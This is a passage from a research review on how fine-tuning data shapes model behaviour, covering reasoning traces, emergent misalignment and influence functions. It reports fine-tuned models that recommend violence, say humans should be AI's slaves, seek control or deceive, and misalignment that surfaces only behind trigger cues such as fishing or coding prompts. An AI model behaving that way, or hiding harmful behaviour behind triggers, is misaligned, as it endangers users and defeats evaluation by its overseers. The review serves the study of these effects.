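Which tokens count towards the loss may also matter when training examples contain no reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) compares examples with an empty reasoning block, examples with no block, and examples with an empty block that the loss ignores. In the last case, the model can learn the answer without learning to leave the block empty.

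### Removing, shuffling and corrupting steps

Guha and colleagues also tried to remove self-reflection from their 12,000 traces by targeting phrases such as "but wait". The average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3, and they conclude that self-reflection and long reasoning are essential. But the average trace shrank from 11,593 to 328 tokens, so the procedure removed 97 per cent of the text, including most of the ordinary reasoning steps. The resulting model solved 5.0 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems. The project's usual starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved about 15 per cent before this training, so if the researchers used it here, training on the stripped traces lowered its score.

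Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered one feature at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces from one teacher, or on altered versions, and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests:

| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 56.7 |
| Unaltered | 66.3 |
| All reflection keywords removed | 63.0 |
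| Traces that reach wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |

Shuffling the text, which keeps its words and length but destroys its order, removed all the benefit of training. Removing the reflection keywords lowered the score by only 3.3 points. The collapse in the OpenThoughts test therefore probably came from losing connected steps rather than words like "wait". Deleting two thirds of the steps produced a model that wrote nine times as many tokens as before fine-tuning and used 45 times as many reflection keywords, but answered fewer questions correctly.

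Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. The claim about content is too strong, since replacing every digit ruined the model's performance. The result for wrong answers is also uncertain. Those traces came from questions the teacher failed, which were probably harder, so difficulty changed along with correctness. And three problems on AIME 2024, which has only 30, account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost. The effect of shuffling is better supported, because accuracy also fell from 89.2 to 81.8 per cent on the 500 problems of MATH500.

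In *First Try Matters* (2025), training on traces with more repeated checking made models check more, but the extra checking added little accuracy. Kang, Deng and colleagues built training sets by cutting traces at different points, from the first appearance of an answer to the sixth, and had the teacher finish each trace. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the set with one appearance per trace covered 6,754 questions and the set with six covered only 3,405. Averaged over two models, training on six appearances raised accuracy by 4.05 points and added 5,636 tokens of checking per answer. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and the extra checking for only 0.3.

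A larger number of questions cannot explain the gain, because the better set had fewer. Examples of correcting mistakes do not seem to explain it either. In a separate test with 6,000 problems, Kang and colleagues varied the share of traces that corrected a wrong answer from 0 to 100 per cent and found no trend in accuracy or in the models' ability to correct themselves. They suggest that traces with more checking teach several ways to solve the same problem. Longer examples might also help for some other reason. Researchers could test this by padding traces to the same length with rephrasings of a single solution.

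### Correlations and the missing experiment

Length, soundness and style usually change together when someone rewrites a trace. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?*, Langner, Pihulski and colleagues (2026) looked for measurable dataset properties that predict how well a model performs after training. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the reasoning in 22,571 Polish examples as a summary, in vague childlike language, or at much greater length. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion- and an 11-billion-parameter model on the original dataset and each of the three rewritten versions.

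On Polish reasoning questions, the larger model did best when trained on the lengthy version, scoring 70.1 per cent compared with 67.1 for the original traces. The smaller model did best when trained on the original traces, scoring 37.4 per cent compared with 30.9 for the lengthy version. Langner and colleagues infer that larger models benefit from redundancy and smaller ones from directness. But the lengthy examples averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the paper lists a training length of 8,192. If the software cut off the excess, many of these examples had no ending, as in *s1*.

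Each correlation in the study is based on the rankings of only four datasets. For the larger model, the redundancy of the text correlated perfectly with scores on a set of hard English problems. That result depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two of the models, or about two questions out of 900. Four datasets can be ranked in 24 orders, so each correlation has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfectly positive by luck. Six of the 108 correlations between a property and a test in the main results are perfect, and luck alone would produce four or five.

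Langner and colleagues leave the causal question to future work, where they plan to use influence functions. An experiment could address it more directly by varying length and soundness independently. A single model would rewrite the same traces in four versions: short and sound, short and flawed, long and sound, and long and flawed. Every example would be complete and fit within the training length. Two more sets, one long and one short, would have their steps shuffled to test the effect of order. Training on each set with several seeds would let researchers estimate each property's separate effect on how many tokens a model writes, how many steps it completes and how many answers it gets right. No one appears to have published such an experiment on reasoning traces.

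## Which features of fine-tuning data produce a harmful persona

The Twitter/X experiment measured personality only by questionnaire, so it left open whether training text can make a model behave like a hostile character in conversation. Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, shows that it can. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, the model then wrote insecure code over 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. Some answers recommended violence, and others said that humans should be slaves to AI.

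### Insecure code and its two controls

Betley and colleagues built two control sets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe and reuse:

| Training set | User's message | Assistant's answer | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Coding task | Code with an unannounced flaw | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding task | Code without the flaw | No |
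| Educational | Request for flawed code, with a legitimate reason | The same flawed code | No |

The secure set pairs the same coding requests with secure code, so neither the requests nor fine-tuning in general can be enough to cause the effect. The flawed code isn't enough either, since the educational set contains the same code with changed requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that perceived intent makes the difference. An assistant has an innocent reason to write insecure code when helping a teacher, but not when giving it to an unsuspecting user.

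In the published *Peer Review File*, the *Nature* referees disagreed about how to interpret the educational result. One considered it striking evidence that training strengthens the motives that would have led a model to produce an output. Another objected that this interpretation treats the model too much like a person, and that the educational messages might just be strong cues to a benign setting. This referee also noted that insecure code often contains words such as "exploit" and "payload", and asked for a control with the same vocabulary in harmless code. The educational set partly meets that request, because its answers contain the same words as the insecure set.

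But the educational messages differ from the originals in several ways at once, because the user asks for the flaw, gives a reason and uses reassuring language. Two more training sets would help separate the effects of these differences. In one, the user would ask for vulnerable code without giving a reason. In the other, the user would mention a security class but ask for working code, and the assistant would supply flawed code anyway. Only the second set should cause misalignment if the request is what prevents it, and only the first should if the reassuring setting is.

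A later result counts against both referees' readings. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set with seven seeds, and the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the researchers wrapped the questions in a message about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper. If the models had learned only innocent motives, mentioning a class should have made no difference, and if benign cues suppress harmful behaviour, it should have lowered the rate. Instead, it triggered misaligned answers. The rate in GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent, so the control works better in the model that Betley and colleagues used for their main result.

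### Unpopular tastes

Training data can cause the effect without containing anything harmful. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that misaligned models tend to prefer music, art and buildings that most people dislike, and tested whether training a model on unpopular preferences would make it misaligned. In the training set, users ask open questions about taste and the assistant names an unpopular preference. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9 per cent of the time on average. Popularity here means how many people share a taste, which a text's wording can convey, whereas wording can't convey the like counts in the Twitter/X data.

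Woodruff's main control replaced the unpopular preferences with popular ones, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, and caused notably less misalignment. The effect is therefore unlikely to come merely from training an assistant to have opinions. Woodruff also tested longer answers, varying the popularity of the preferences and the strength of the wording independently. Unpopular preferences caused misalignment even when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

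One reader asked whether the model had become evil or merely contrarian, since many harmful opinions are also unpopular. The reader proposed testing it on unpopular but sound views, such as that "follow your passion" is poor career advice, which a contrarian model should keep and an evil one should drop. Another reader replied that many of the standard questions ask for advice, and that the judge marks an answer as misaligned if following it would do harm. That makes contrariness alone less likely to explain the whole rate of misaligned answers, but the proposed test would be more direct.

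Gupta, Nutter and colleagues interpret this kind of result differently in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the unpopular preferences and, separately, on harmless but crude answers about excrement. Among coherent answers, 5.88 per cent were misaligned after training on the preferences and 4.52 per cent after training on the crude answers. They treat these rates as a baseline for the misalignment that any unusual but benign training set might cause, which a study of harmful data should subtract before attributing misalignment to the data's harmfulness.

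The popular-preference control is evidence against the idea that any departure from normal assistant behaviour has the same effect. However, the unpopular preferences probably depart further from that behaviour than the popular ones do. A model presumably assigns a lower probability to an assistant praising out-of-tune recorder solos than to one praising Mozart, so the unpopular answers would have a higher loss and usually cause larger updates. A third set could control for this by using preferences that are as improbable as the unpopular ones but that nobody finds distasteful, such as a fondness for an obscure but respected composer.

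### The same content in another format

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the format of the training data matters when the content stays the same. They turned bad medical advice and unpopular preferences into code. For example, a question about music became a request for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, with the same answer inside the function. They also converted the insecure code into questions and answers about programming. In every model and dataset they tested, the converted data caused less misalignment than the original, by an average of 52.5 per cent.

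They argue that advice produces more misalignment because it resembles the evaluation questions. This fits the first two conversions but not the third, where turning the insecure code into advice reduced misalignment when it should have increased it. All three conversions involved rewriting the data, so rewriting itself may have weakened the effect. A control rewrite that kept the original format would show how much.

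Converting the insecure code also changed more than its format. In the published example, the original answer contains a loose pattern for checking web addresses and doesn't mention it. In the converted answer, the assistant says that the pattern is fine and that tightening it would be "unnecessary fussiness". Betley and colleagues explain the effect by what the assistant conceals from the user, so openly recommending the flaw instead of hiding it could matter more than the change in format.

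Response length can mislead in a similar way. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially reported that a few aligned examples erased misalignment almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of this effect. When the lengths were equalised without changing the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

### A grid of domains and tasks

Most training sets in this field contain bad advice, so a study that compares medical with financial data changes the topic but not what the assistant is doing. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied both. They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks:

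| Task | What the user wants | What a misaligned answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A recommendation for a personal situation | Endorses a dangerous course of action |
| Tutoring | An explanation of how something works | Teaches a distorted account that leaves out safety |
| Critique | A judgement of a draft or a post | Praises the more dangerous option |
| Summarisation | A short version of a passage | Removes warnings and plays down risks |

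Each of the 12 cells has 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, and every prompt has both an aligned and a misaligned answer. The researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on the misaligned answers from one cell at a time, then tested each model on all 12 cells and on a broader set of 240 prompts covering 29 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

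Misalignment usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task, even when the domain was different. Advice and tutoring also spread strongly to each other, possibly because both can tell the user what to do. The choice of training task also affected the total amount of misalignment far more than the choice of domain did. For OLMo-3-7B, the average rates over all 12 test cells were:

| Training data grouped by | Average misalignment rate (%) |
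|---|---|
| Task | Tutoring 62.7, advice 52.3, critique 46.7, summarisation 24.2 |
| Domain | Finance 47.9, medicine 46.1, sports 45.5 |

The averages differ by up to 38.5 points between tasks and by only 2.4 between domains. Part of the gap between tasks may come from the severity of the examples. The researchers accepted training summaries with alignment scores below 40 but required scores below 30 for the other tasks, so the misaligned summaries may be milder. Even without summarisation, the tasks differ by 16 points.

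Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves much more than a request to summarise a text on mathematics. Askin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate this for each prompt in the broader set and balanced the ratings across the four tasks, so differences between test tasks in that set should not come from this factor alone. Prompts that left more room did produce higher misalignment rates.

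The researchers built an artificial version of the grid so they could control similarity directly. Each prompt is a short walk through a network of abstract steps, written as arbitrary tokens. A domain determines which steps can occur and in what order, and a task is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk. Every rule has two versions, such as "give the last step" and "give the first step". The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on both versions, then tuned it to use the first version everywhere. They then trained it for about ten updates on the second version in a single cell of the grid.

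In one experiment, the share of second-version answers on the trained task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, including one with almost nothing in common with the training domain. It rose by 28 to 78 points on two tasks with similar rules, and barely rose in any domain on an unrelated task. A second experiment varied the similarity of domains and tasks in steps, and task similarity again had the stronger effect. The two kinds of similarity have different scales, though, so the comparison of unrelated domains with unrelated tasks is more convincing than the comparison of intermediate steps. Neither version of an answer is harmful, so the artificial grid reproduces only how the change spreads.

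### Separating the teacher from the text

When a model learns from text that a misaligned teacher wrote, the teacher's tendencies and the properties of the text are confounded. Askin and colleagues separated them using distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. One model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities. They used two versions of Qwen3-14B, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summarisation, in all four combinations. The students' misalignment rates, in per cent, were:

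| Teacher | Writer of the text | Medical tutoring | Sports summarisation | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 52.8 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summarisation | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 | 51.7 |
| Sports summarisation | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 | 12.8 |
| Sports summarisation | Sports summarisation | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

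This is a two-by-two factorial experiment. Changing the teacher from sports summarisation to medical tutoring raises the average by 37.7 points, while the same change to the writer lowers it by 1.3. In the first row, a student of the medical tutoring teacher did more harm when giving medical advice than when tutoring on finance. This is an exception to the rule about tasks, and it shows that a shared domain can outweigh a shared task if the two tasks are closely related.

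The text still affected how much misalignment the student learned. With Llama 3.1 8B, distillation on general prompts produced a misalignment rate of 71.5 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent on mathematics problems, even though the mathematics set had over six times as many examples. In a smaller comparison, distillation on correct reference solutions to mathematics problems produced a rate of 21.8 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the untrained model. A misaligned teacher can therefore pass on some of its behaviour through text that contains nothing wrong.

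An aligned teacher had the opposite effect. When Askin and colleagues distilled it into misaligned Llama students, using the same harmful answers that had misaligned them, the students' average misalignment rate fell from 75.3 to 3.3 per cent. The students had become misaligned through ordinary fine-tuning on those answers, in which a model learns to predict the text itself, without a teacher. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment spreads and the data controls how much of it spreads.

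### Cues that hide the trait

If all the harmful examples in a training set share a cue, such as a topic or a format, a model can learn to behave harmfully only when the cue is present. The trait will then seem weak or absent in an evaluation that lacks the cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary evaluation questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

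They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat and tested the models with and without a coding prompt, which tells the model to write its answer as a Python string. The misalignment rates, in per cent, were:

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, no prompt | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, no prompt | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
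| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

A small amount of chat data seems to remove the trait when the model is tested with the ordinary questions, but not when it is tested with the coding prompt. With that prompt, cutting the insecure code from 90 to 20 per cent of the mix lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate by only 2.7 points. Even a mix with 5 per cent insecure code produced some misalignment when the cue was present. These results partly answer the second *Nature* referee's question about what happens when only a small part of the data is unsafe.

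The rate that an evaluation reports therefore depends on how many of its prompts contain the cue. If the share is *q*, and the rates with and without the cue are *r*₁ and *r*₀, the overall rate is

*r* = *q r*₁ + (1 − *q*) *r*₀

When GPT-4o is fine-tuned on data containing 20 per cent insecure code, the rate is below 0.4 per cent in an evaluation without the cue. If a tenth of the prompts contained the cue, the rate would be between 2.2 and 2.6 per cent.

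Training on the chat data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the coding prompt was still 0.41 per cent, but in this case the trait itself had weakened.

In inoculation prompting, some developers deliberately add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, then leave it out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with a dataset that contains 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the test used the same answer format as those examples. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never claimed to be Hitler when tested without the instruction, but nearly always did when tested with it. The instruction "Never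 adopt any unexpected characters" also set off the behaviour at substantial rates, so the wording acted as a trigger even when its meaning was reversed.

In research on perceived intent, any sentence that gives the assistant an innocent motive can also act as a cue. If researchers test a model only without that sentence, they can't tell whether it never learned the harmful behaviour or learned to confine it to prompts that contain the sentence. The format experiment has the same problem. The models that Li, Dai and colleagues trained on code might be less harmful in general, or they might give harmful answers only to coding requests. Testing the models trained on each format with questions in every format would separate these possibilities.

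### Thresholds, filters and judges

Most of these studies use the rule that Betley and colleagues introduced, which counts an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adopts these thresholds as established practice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also accepts a coherence score of exactly 50. This difference matters if the judge favours round numbers, because many scores then fall exactly on a threshold. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers, varying the judge and how they treated scores on the threshold, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

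Differences of that size make rates from separate studies hard to compare. They matter less within one study, where the same judge scores every model, unless the judge's errors depend on the property being tested. For example, a judge might detect harmful intent more reliably in a plain sentence than in a Python function.

The coherence threshold filters out nonsense, which damaged models sometimes write. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* explains that a judge may give nonsense a low alignment score, so without the filter the misalignment rate would rise whenever fluency fell. Askin and colleagues keep incoherent answers in the total, while Gupta and colleagues report a share of coherent answers only. If 20 of 100 answers are harmful and coherent and another 30 are incoherent, the first method gives a rate of 20 per cent and the second gives 28.6 per cent.

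The filter also can't distinguish fluent harmful answers caused by a change in character from those caused by lost knowledge. A model that has forgotten some medical facts could give dangerous advice in perfect English. Gupta and colleagues think this explanation is neglected, although they acknowledge that some studies, including the original one, check capabilities. In the fish-recipe experiment, GPT-4o kept its original score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, so a general loss of knowledge is unlikely to explain its harmful replies about the sea.

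Evidence on the judges' reliability is mixed. Askin and colleagues found that Gemini's verdicts on 400 answers agreed with a person's 88 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Li, Dai and colleagues compared graded scores instead, and found a correlation of about 0.6 between GPT-5.4 and human annotators. They call this reliable, and it may be good enough for averages over many answers, but it leaves considerable doubt about the score of any single answer.

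### One rate, several kinds of harm

Two models can have the same misalignment rate and behave very differently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. The paper's benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight behaviours separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, false statements and sycophancy. It contains 3,202 test items, whereas many earlier studies used about 50 questions and some used fewer than ten.

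The benchmark addresses several of the problems above. It compares each model before and after fine-tuning and excludes test items from the training domain, such as requests for malware when the model was trained on insecure code. It also tracks refusals, coherence and capability. For 12 of the 13 training sets, it includes a control model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, to measure how much of the change comes from the answers. These controls changed very little, which suggests that the test prompts don't provoke harmful replies from just any fine-tuned model.

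Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of the 13 datasets and found that models with almost the same overall rate could have very different profiles. A researcher who compares two training properties by overall rate alone could therefore conclude that they have the same effect when one causes deception and the other abuse. They used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some differences between profiles may be due to chance.

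Gupta and colleagues distinguish between claims that a behaviour occurs, that it has harmful consequences, and that a particular factor causes it. The claim that a property of training data produces a harmful persona is of the third kind, so a high misalignment rate isn't enough to support it. The researcher has to change the property and test rival explanations. The second *Nature* referee questioned the word "persona" because the harmful answers were a minority and came from evaluations with a lot of random sampling. Li, Dai and colleagues have since found harmful answers without any random sampling, which partly answers this objection.

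One reply to demands for stronger evidence is that waiting can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues agree that early findings can justify monitoring and other precautions. They object to presenting uncertain findings as settled, because overclaiming can divert resources from real risks and damage safety researchers' credibility.

### Interventions and correlations

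Experiments support a role for perceived intent, format and task, since changing each one in the training data changed the amount or spread of misalignment. The datasets used to test intent are the most closely matched in text, because their harmful answers are identical, but changing the request also supplies a cue. The evidence on task is the most extensive, covering three model families and an artificial replication. The format result is the least secure, because nobody has shown how much of the decrease comes from rewriting. Woodruff's experiment supports a fourth feature, the popularity of the tastes an assistant expresses, although it may also have changed how improbable the answers were.

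The evidence that similarity between the training data and the test prompt affects harm is correlational. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using whichever layer of the model gave the best result, so the relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports that overlap between training and test prompts in the activations could explain differences in alignment scores.

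Other features of the prompts, such as how open-ended they are, could explain the correlation. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, and they also leave more room for harmful answers. For insecure code, Li, Dai and colleagues found no strong link between open-endedness and closeness to the training data, so open-endedness cannot explain the correlation there.

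They also use distance to argue against the idea that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. When they told four models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, the correlation averaged −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 in OLMo to +0.69 in Gemma. OLMo's correlation was about the same as the one produced by fine-tuning on insecure code (−0.65), so the contrast between instruction and fine-tuning does not hold for every model.

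The link between how well a model knows a task and how far misalignment spreads is also a correlation. In the artificial grid, misalignment spread further across domains for tasks the model had learned well, but this comparison covers only six tasks, which differed in their rules as well as their difficulty. Askin and colleagues did change the pretraining data, raising the share of second-version answers from 32.5 to 100 per cent. For the hardest task, the rate of such answers outside the training cell rose from about 7 to 15 per cent, while for the easiest it stayed between 15 and 18 per cent.

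Researchers could test the effect of distance in a similar way, by rewording the training prompts so that the original model's activations on them are closer to its activations on the test questions, then retraining with the same answers.

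## How influence estimation works

Leave-one-out retraining measures one example's contribution directly, by training the model again without that example. Doing this for each of *n* examples takes *n* + 1 training runs. Paulo and colleagues had 5,900 examples of bad career advice and trained 12 models for each filtered version, so leave-one-out retraining with 12 models per omitted example would take about 70,800 runs.

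Removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced misalignment by 5 points, an average of 0.004 points per example. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an effect that small by retraining would take about 3.5 million runs with the example and as many without it. Influence estimation replaces this retraining with a calculation.

### Deriving the formula

The idea comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation below follows *Under the Influence*. Let *L*(θ) be the average loss over the *n* training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it.

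1. **Reweight one example.** Add ε ℓ(θ, *z*) to the average loss, where *z* is the example and ε is its extra weight. Setting ε to 0 gives the original training, and setting it to −1/*n* removes the example.

2. **Find the shift in the parameters.** At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy

 ∇*L*(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(θ(ε), *z*) = 0

 Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

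 *H* dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(θ̂, *z*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, *z*)

 Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *L*.

3. **Project the shift on the behaviour.** Let φ(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the strength of a trait. By the chain rule,

 dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, *z*)

This last quantity is the influence score. To predict the effect of removing the example, multiply it by −1/*n*.

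The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss on the example increases fastest. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the parameters the opposite way. The inverse Hessian converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, and ∇φ measures how strongly the behaviour responds to each parameter.

Including the Hessian can reverse the ranking of training examples by influence. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and the behaviour responds equally to both. One example has the gradient (2, 0) and another has (0, 1). Without the Hessian, the first example looks twice as influential. Dividing by the curvatures gives 0.2 for the first example and 10 for the second. The curvatures differ because the rest of the data constrains the first parameter much more tightly than the second.

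A positive score means that the example promotes the trait if φ is the trait's strength, but that it makes a particular answer less likely if φ is the loss on that answer. Papers differ in whether they keep the minus sign. *Under the Influence* drops it, so its high scores mark examples that help the model predict the answer.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts that a question of difficulty *x* needs θ*x* steps of reasoning. The loss is half the squared error, and there are four training examples. The best fit is θ = 2. The behaviour of interest is the model's prediction for a question of difficulty 3, which is 3θ = 6 steps.

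The Hessian is the average of *x*², or 2.5. Example D has difficulty 2 and five steps, so its gradient is (2 × 2 − 5) × 2 = −2. The predicted effect of removing it is ¼ × 3 × (1/2.5) × (−2) = −0.6 steps. Refitting the model without D gives θ = 1.67 and a prediction of 5 steps, so the actual effect is −1 step.

| Removed example | Difficulty | Steps | Predicted change | Change after retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
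| A | 1 | 1 | +0.30 | +0.33 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −0.30 | −0.33 |
| C | 2 | 3 | +0.60 | +1.00 |
| D | 2 | 5 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The formula gets every sign and the ranking right but underestimates every effect, because it uses the curvature of the full dataset, and removing an example also removes that example's curvature. With 100 copies of each example, the predicted effect of removing one copy of D is −0.00600 and the actual effect is −0.00602. A large dataset does not guarantee such accuracy, because a large model may have parameters that only a few examples constrain. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing data when a model has many parameters relative to the number of examples, even if the model is simple.

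### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the change in weight is small. Neural networks usually violate the first two assumptions. Developers stop training early, and a large network has many directions in which its parameters can move without changing the loss, so its Hessian has no inverse. Researchers therefore substitute the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no negative curvature for the usual losses, and add a small number λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this combination.

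Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the discrepancy between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from a random start can reach a different minimum from retraining that starts at the finished model.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the original ones.
- Retraining an unconverged model also changes it simply by training it for longer.
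- The formula treats a curved response as a straight line.
- Software only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

The first three accounted for most of the discrepancy in all the neural networks they tested. They conclude that the formula gives a fairly accurate answer to a different question. It approximates the parameters that minimise

average of *D*ᵢ(θ, θ̂) − (1/*n*) ℓ(θ, *z*) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

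where *D*ᵢ measures how far the prediction on training example *i* has moved from the finished model's prediction. The second term rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third penalises movement of the parameters. The result is the finished model after it has partly unlearned one example, with its other predictions changed as little as possible. They call this the proximal Bregman response function.

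One study compared influence estimates with two targets, retraining from scratch and the proximal Bregman response, by removing 20 examples, one at a time, from the training data of five image classifiers. The rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining and between 0.52 and 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response. The researchers consider the second match good enough for finding mislabelled examples. But a developer who plans to filter the data and train again needs to know the effect of retraining, and estimates that match the proximal Bregman response well may still get that effect wrong.

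Damping turns out to have a useful interpretation, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive. In a direction with curvature σ, the original formula multiplies a gradient by 1/σ. After *K* steps of size η, however, training has only moved the parameters by a multiple of

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

For 100 steps of size 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01, the original formula gives 100, while the limited training gives 9.5. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives 1/(0.01 + 0.1), or 9.1. Damping therefore roughly corrects for training that stopped before the parameters converged.

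### Approximating the Hessian

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. One layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian alone has 5.6 trillion entries. The main methods differ in how they avoid calculating this matrix.

Gradient similarity compares the example's gradient with the behaviour's gradient and leaves out the Hessian. It needs one gradient per example and no other preparation. TrackStar first multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it to fewer entries while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then estimates curvature from the average products of the shortened gradients' entries. It also gives less weight to directions common to all the test questions, and it needs one extra pass over the data.

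K-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. This lets it represent the layer's curvature with two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. For the layer above, these have about 10 million entries in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and re-estimates the curvature along each, which takes another pass over the data. In *Under the Influence*, this correction barely changed the scores, which had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 with those from K-FAC. Processing the test questions in batches, with a simplified gradient for each, changed the scores much more, and their correlation with the other versions fell to between 0.20 and 0.75.

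*TRAK* (2023) trains several models on random subsets of the data, compresses their gradients with random matrices and combines the resulting influence scores. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, attribute the inaccuracy of such methods to approximate curvature, incomplete training and information lost in compressing the gradients. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) estimates a covariance over nearby parameter settings instead of inverting the Hessian.

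### Following the training run

Unrolling drops the assumption that training reached a minimum and differentiates the training steps themselves. If an example shifts a parameter slightly at one step, every later step of plain gradient descent multiplies that shift by 1 − ησ, where η is the step size and σ is the curvature. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, the factor is 0.8, and about 1 per cent of the shift remains after 20 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 98 per cent remains. Adding up what remains of the shifts from every step at which the example appeared gives its total effect on the final parameters.

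Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradients and curvature as constant within each. It needs only a handful of checkpoints (they used six) and takes about as much compute as running EK-FAC on each. Unlike the original formula, it can also distinguish early from late stages of training.

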